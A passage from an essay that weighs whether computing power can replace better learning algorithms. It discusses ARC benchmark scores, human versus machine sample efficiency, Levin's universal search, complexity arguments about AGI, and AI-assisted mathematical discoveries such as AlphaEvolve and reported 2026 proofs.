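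This doesn't make the network a small general reasoner. It trained only on puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each one by swapping colours and moving, rotating or reflecting the grids. These copies supplied knowledge about which changes leave a rule intact. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version that scored 40% with a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and 29.25% without the vote.

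They also found that the network solved nothing when the label identifying each puzzle was blank or wrong. A label is useful only after training has adjusted it, so the network, unlike a person, can't solve a new puzzle without first training on it. The network had already reached most of its accuracy after the first of four rounds of revision, so long chains of reasoning don't explain its success.

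The result shows that a method suited to one kind of puzzle can replace an enormous number of parameters. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a later, stronger example, a network of 75 million parameters that took just over four hours to train and test on one chip. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network. The network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

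### Teenagers and driverless cars

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever thinks the second student will have the better career, and that language models are like the first student, only more so.

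Driving is a popular example of the gap. A teenager can learn the basics in about ten hours of practice. By September 2025, the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered about 127 million miles, and Waymo had simulated billions more. Chollet cites an early experiment in which Waymo researchers trained a network to copy human drivers in 30 million recorded situations, about 60 days of continuous driving, but this wasn't enough to teach it to drive.

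However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. Waymo's cars drove most of their miles carrying passengers, and they didn't need all of those miles to learn. Chollet's own rule is to compare how much experience two learners need to reach the same level of skill, and teenagers and Waymo's cars don't reach the same level. Teenagers crash much more often than experienced adults, while Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

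Before those ten hours, the teenager has also spent 16 years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. By this count, a small child has had more data than a large language model trained on ten trillion tokens of text, which is about 4 × 10¹³ bytes. But much of what a child sees is the same few rooms, and Chollet counts only new and relevant information as experience. Children who are blind from birth receive far less data and still learn to talk and reason.

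Evolution also supplies some knowledge. Chollet calls it an extremely low-bandwidth source because it can pass on only what mattered to survival and stayed the same for a very long time. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but he doubts that it can explain their ability at mathematics or programming, which are too recent to have shaped human evolution. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning.

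Language is a hard case for the view that prior data explains the whole gap. A 13-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while a model trained on ten trillion tokens has read about 75,000 times as many words. The model has learned much more, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages, but the child could hold a conversation long before 13. Evolution and childhood experience therefore probably explain much of people's advantage in driving, but less of their advantage in language and mathematics.

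### Whether resources can buy generalisation

More resources improve generalisation if a learner with more computing power needs fewer examples, or can handle less familiar tasks, while its method, built-in knowledge and practice stay the same. Giving a system more practice on similar tasks doesn't count, because that adds experience.

Larger language models do learn from fewer examples in this sense. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 60 trillion tokens to reach an error of 2.1. One with 10 billion parameters needs about 310 billion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters needs about 110 billion tokens. But even an infinitely large model would need about 50 billion tokens.

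That formula assumes a standard training method that uses each piece of text once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how much a developer could improve on this with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They estimated that combining repeated training, stronger safeguards against overfitting, larger models and groups of models could achieve the same error with about a fifth of the data. That is a real saving, but tiny compared with a 75,000-fold gap.

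Methods that do more computation on each example can learn from much less experience. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each. It nearly matched DeepMind's 2015 program with 1/500 of the experience that program used. It did this partly by learning a model of each game and planning with it. That takes extra computation, but researchers also had to devise the method that uses it.

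In the ARC results, o3's improvement from 75.7% to 87.5% is the one fairly clean example of more computing power improving generalisation. Scores later rose far more on ARC-AGI-3, but the cause is harder to identify. OpenAI changed its models' training between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, and doesn't say how much of the gain came from compute, better methods or practice on similar games. ARC Prize had already found in 2025 that models used the colour codes of its puzzles without being told them, which suggests that the format was familiar. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% on the lowest reasoning setting and 98.6% on the highest, so more reasoning during the test explains little of its success.

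Even so, these results weaken Sutskever's claim as a description of finished models. A language model's training still takes vastly more data than a person's education, but the trained model can now learn some unfamiliar games from less experience than most people need. If developers produced this ability mainly with data and computing power, they prepared the model much as evolution and childhood prepare a teenager, through a long process that reduces the experience needed for later learning. The results also count against the core-algorithm view's prediction that models without the core would keep needing heavy practice in each new domain, at least for domains as small as these games.

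ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Driving would be a harder test. If a general model with no driving in its training data learned to drive safely after ten hours on real roads, it would be very hard to defend the claim that people learn in a way that machines don't.

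## Whether computing power can find the algorithms

Someone had to discover the methods by which today's models learn. A defender of the resource view can reply that discovering methods also takes only computing power, because a large enough search will eventually find any algorithm worth having. This is true in theory, and a single short program could carry out the search.

### Levin's universal search

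In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described one method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check. It works like this:

1. It runs every possible program, switching between them so that they all make progress.
2. It gives shorter programs more time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share.
3. Whenever a program prints a possible solution, it checks the solution and stops if it is correct.

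If some program of *l* bits finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, Levin's search takes at most about 2^*l* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*l* depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant. Up to that constant, Levin's search is as fast as the best possible algorithm. If P = NP, it already finds seating plans in polynomial time whenever they exist, although nobody knows which of its programs finds them.

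The constant makes the method useless in practice. Few interesting programs fit into 100 characters, but even a program that short has 800 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰ is about 10²⁴¹. A thousand times more hardware lets the search reach programs ten bits longer, which is little more than one extra character. In 2002 Hutter described a variant that reduces the constant factor to 5, but it first has to search through proofs about programs, which also takes an astronomical amount of time.

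The factor is so large because the search in effect guesses each bit of the program by tossing a coin. A better guesser needs far fewer attempts. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and is the only one that works. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 95% would need about 2 × 10²² attempts on average to write it. At 99% it would need about 23,000, and at 99.9% about three. Real problems are easier, since many proofs may work and a model can correct its own mistakes. Even so, a slightly better guesser can replace an enormous amount of hardware. So whether computing power can find algorithms depends largely on whether it can produce good guessers.

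### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, so that no feasible amount of computing power can produce a system that guesses human behaviour well enough.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, within a length limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 25%. The required margin over chance can shrink as situations take more bits to describe, but no faster than one over some fixed power of the number of bits. For situations that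 take 1,000 bits to describe, a margin of one in a thousand could be enough. The method doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that no efficient method can do this, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The argument then goes roughly like this:

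1. Suppose that some efficient method could do what Dr. Ingenia wants.
2. Give it the data from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times and test each program it produces on new data.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, there is none.
5. So the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible.
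6. So no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades, however impressive it looks, will be a "decoy" that behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the second step is a mistake. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves. Such a method could work on human data but fail on the arbitrary data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

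Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. If the proof were sound, it would also show that no program can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof actually establishes that every efficient learning method fails on some data that a computer could easily generate, such as the pseudorandom strings that Finzi and colleagues discuss.

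Guerzhoy rejects a possible repair to the proof, which relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy argues that failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key isn't an interesting failure, because other people can't predict them either.

The reply seems to refute the proof, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even a correct version of the proof would apply only to imitating people, and a machine could be very good at finding algorithms without behaving much like a person.

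### Whether evolution was lucky

Evolution found general intelligence by trial and error, but the post *Computation complexity of AGI design* challenges the inference that a search can therefore succeed. The post measures how hard a design is to find with a quantity due to Levin, the length of a program that produces the design plus the logarithm of that program's running time. Levin's search would take time roughly equal to two to the power of this quantity. The post conjectures that highly intelligent programs score too high for any feasible search to find one.

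Evolution's success would then be an accident. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely accident happens somewhere, and intelligent observers exist only where it happened. So we could infer almost nothing about its odds from our own existence. The post suggests that one crucial part of human intelligence appeared by luck in an ancestor much like a chimpanzee, and that natural selection then quickly improved the other parts to make use of it. If so, engineers would do better to copy the brain than to search for a design of their own.

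One commenter objected that an engineer needs only a program that works, not a particular one. A long random string scores very high on Levin's measure, yet anyone can produce one by tossing coins. Defending the conjecture would require showing that intelligent programs are rare as well as complicated, and the post gives only loose analogies for that.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy argues from the same idea that if producing beings with human language is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe that such an unlikely event happened. It seems even easier to doubt that the problem is intractable.

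Some other evidence is less distorted by luck. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that fairly intelligent animals, such as octopuses and crows, evolved separately from our own ancestors. We would be here whether or not octopuses could solve puzzles, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can get at least that far without extraordinary luck, though it is little evidence of how much luck the remaining steps to human intelligence required.

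If evolution didn't need luck to produce general intelligence, it sets an upper limit on how hard the algorithms are to find. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that because mutation and selection fitted general reasoning into a 1,000-cubic-centimetre box that runs on about 10 watts, the algorithms "can't be too complicated in an absolute sense". Commenters replied that evolution had an unimaginable amount of computation, and that its success shows the search is possible but not that it is easy. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁵ times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At that scale, repeating evolution is no more practical than many other brute-force searches.

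But evolution is an inefficient way to search. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that people have designed engines and computer chips that evolution never produced in billions of years, with far less trial and error. Language models can also make informed guesses, and researchers have used them to guide searches for new algorithms.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles Levin's search with a better way of guessing programs. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to improve on. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. DeepMind found that results got worse when it removed the evolutionary part or used only a small language model, so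 both the search and the quality of the guesses mattered.

A team of mathematicians then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several fields. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a team member, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. With AlphaEvolve, the team could work on dozens of problems without an expert having to spend years on them full time. AlphaEvolve also seemed to do better when the prompts included encouragement such as "You can do this", though the team doesn't know why.

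A search that keeps whatever scores slightly better would be expected to find small improvements to known solutions. Such improvements are little evidence about whether the search can produce insight, which often means abandoning the approach that currently scores best.

### The unit distance conjecture

The May 2026 result that Byrnes compared with AlphaZero's games was a better test, because it required a change of approach. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours if the unit is one grid square, but 12 if the unit is five squares, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other distances give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

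An internal OpenAI model found one that does. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that the arrangement gains roughly 1% more pairs every time the number of points doubles. The gain is tiny for any number of points one could draw, but it compounds to a factor of about 20,000 after a thousand doublings. Erdős's conjecture implied that the gain per doubling would shrink towards zero.

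The model built its arrangements from number systems used in algebraic number theory, a field that had seemed largely unrelated to the problem. It kept the scale fixed and switched to a richer number system at each step. Sawin explains that the obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one number system, leads back to Erdős's figure.

Thomas Bloom, another of the mathematicians who examined the proof, said that to find it a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised theory well enough to do so. Most of these requirements fit the resource view. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, which are close to computation and memory. Trying to prove Erdős wrong is also less of a gamble for a machine,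 because it can try to prove and disprove a conjecture at the same time.

Critics thought the achievement also showed the limits of AI. Ars Technica (2026) argued that the model had cleverly combined existing ideas but "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people substantially improved on the result within weeks. But combining ideas from distant fields is a large part of what mathematicians call insight, so the criticism is mainly about what kind of insight the model showed.

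The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises the more useful objection that the discovery didn't necessarily require a more capable model. A mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result, though anyone repeating the experiment had the advantage of knowing that the conjecture was false. OpenAI might have searched through many open problems until it solved one. If an already available model could do most of the work needed for the discovery, the decision to use more computing power on the problem deserves some of the credit.

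### The idea behind the Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes several numbers and calculates new ones by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a polynomial map on complex numbers never gives the same output for two different inputs very close together, it never does so for inputs farther apart either.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map from three numbers to three numbers that breaks this rule. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

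The map is easy to check, but Terence Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it. He explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, of degree up to seven. A general map of this kind has 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each polynomial, but 1,329 quantities must all equal zero for it to satisfy the conjecture's condition.

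The reason it works is short, though, and mostly school algebra. Multiplying *x* − 1 by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives a cubic. Multiplying *x* − 2 by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3) gives the same cubic, and so does multiplying *x* − 3 by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). If the two factors are the input and the cubic is the output, three different inputs have the same output.

But those inputs are far apart. If the factors change slightly, so that the cubic's roots become 1.01, 1.98 and 3.01, anyone who knows that the single factor's root was close to 1 can tell that it is now 1.01. So nearby inputs can be told apart as long as the two factors share no root, and multiplication behaves as a counterexample should.

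It isn't yet a counterexample, because the input has too many numbers. The two factors have five coefficients between them, while a cubic has four. Doubling one factor and halving the other also leaves the cubic unchanged. Two conditions deal with this:

- The resultant of the two factors must equal 1. The resultant is a number that is zero when the factors share a root. It doubles when someone doubles the single factor and halves the other one, so this condition rules out both problems.
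- One coefficient of the cubic must equal 1, which leaves three free coefficients in the output.

The inputs that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional set. The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so the idea works only if polynomials can convert each into the other. They can for this set, though not for most curved sets. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

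Mathematicians worked out this account after the announcement, so it doesn't reveal how Claude Fable reached the map. It does show how an insight differs from a brute-force search. Someone who adjusts coefficients faces 1,329 equations, but multiplying factors gives most of the desired behaviour automatically. No realistic amount of extra hardware would make up for lacking that idea, but running a general language model helped to find it.

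### Hundreds of results in one release

A few successes among many attempts could be luck. In August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open mathematics problems. It had also tried others without success, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The October release gives a better idea of the success rate. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had one model try about 4,000 problems, using mostly the same prompt, which told it to give a full solution even if the problem was open. The model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, using about three hours of compute per solution on average. Even if all 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total would be only about 32 hours per group. Hours are a loose measure of compute, since a model can run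 on one chip or a thousand, but a blind search would take far more.

The results included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new. This weakens the criticism that AI only recombines known techniques. The same model found the faster method for multiplying tables of numbers, although nobody has found a case where it is quicker in practice.

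In November OpenAI released another algorithm, this one for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within fixed limits. A factory might use it to choose the most profitable mix of products from its materials. Earlier algorithms were efficient, but the guaranteed maximum number of steps depended on how many digits the data had. In the new one, the maximum number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of choices and limits. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in the field. Computing power has therefore found algorithms by running a model that designed them.

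### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42% to 67%.

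In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip away from the line. This was one of the few problems in the release that needed more than the standard prompt. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime and called the new result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

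Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to this proof and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". So a person made at least one important choice but didn't have all the ideas.

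The ideas in the proof are harder to identify. It is 17 million lines of computer code, and several proof-checking programs have confirmed every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof is so long and rough that no one can yet tell how much of either it contains. It also isn't clear that only a machine could have found a proof, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

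### What the computing power bought

These discoveries are good evidence for one part of the resource view. The same model worked on both geometry and complexity theory with the same prompt, so OpenAI didn't need a separate insight algorithm for each. A general learning method, a lot of human writing, training on problems and a few hours of running time were enough. No one had to understand how mathematicians get ideas before building a machine that produces them.

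The discoveries don't show that more computing power would have produced them whatever method was used. In the example of the 1,000-token proof, a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right needs about 10¹⁸ times as many attempts as one with a 99% chance. If older and newer models differ by anything like that much, running an old model for longer could not realistically have replaced training a better one. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models suggest that better training took more than larger final training runs.

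A fairly simple experiment could show how far extra running time can replace better training: give older models the problems from the October release, with a hundred times more running time than the newer model had. If the older models solved most of them, running time would explain most of the newer model's success. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's success with the unit distance problem hints at this, but it is only one problem, and its solution was already public.

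The critics are also right that much of the value lies in the algorithm or idea itself. Once the linear programming algorithm exists, anybody can use it on a cheap computer, and no supercomputer running an older method can offer the same guarantee. But this counts against the resource view only if finding the algorithm takes something that resources can't supply. In these cases a model found the algorithm or idea after being trained with a method that people devised.

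Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of bad guesses with little harm, both in training and in use. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody can check a wedding plan by running a program, and a couple won't want to test different plans by holding many weddings.

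Learning algorithms also take a lot of compute to test, which matters a great deal if, as Byrnes and others think, an important one is missing. Researchers can test a new method on a small network with little compute, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and grew with compute. A search that judged methods only by small experiments could easily reject the best one. If each serious test took even 10²⁴ operations, the compute for one of the largest training runs of 2026 would be enough for about a hundred tests. An AI system that looks for the next learning method will therefore need to guess much better than one that looks for proofs, or find a way to predict from small experiments what will work at scale.
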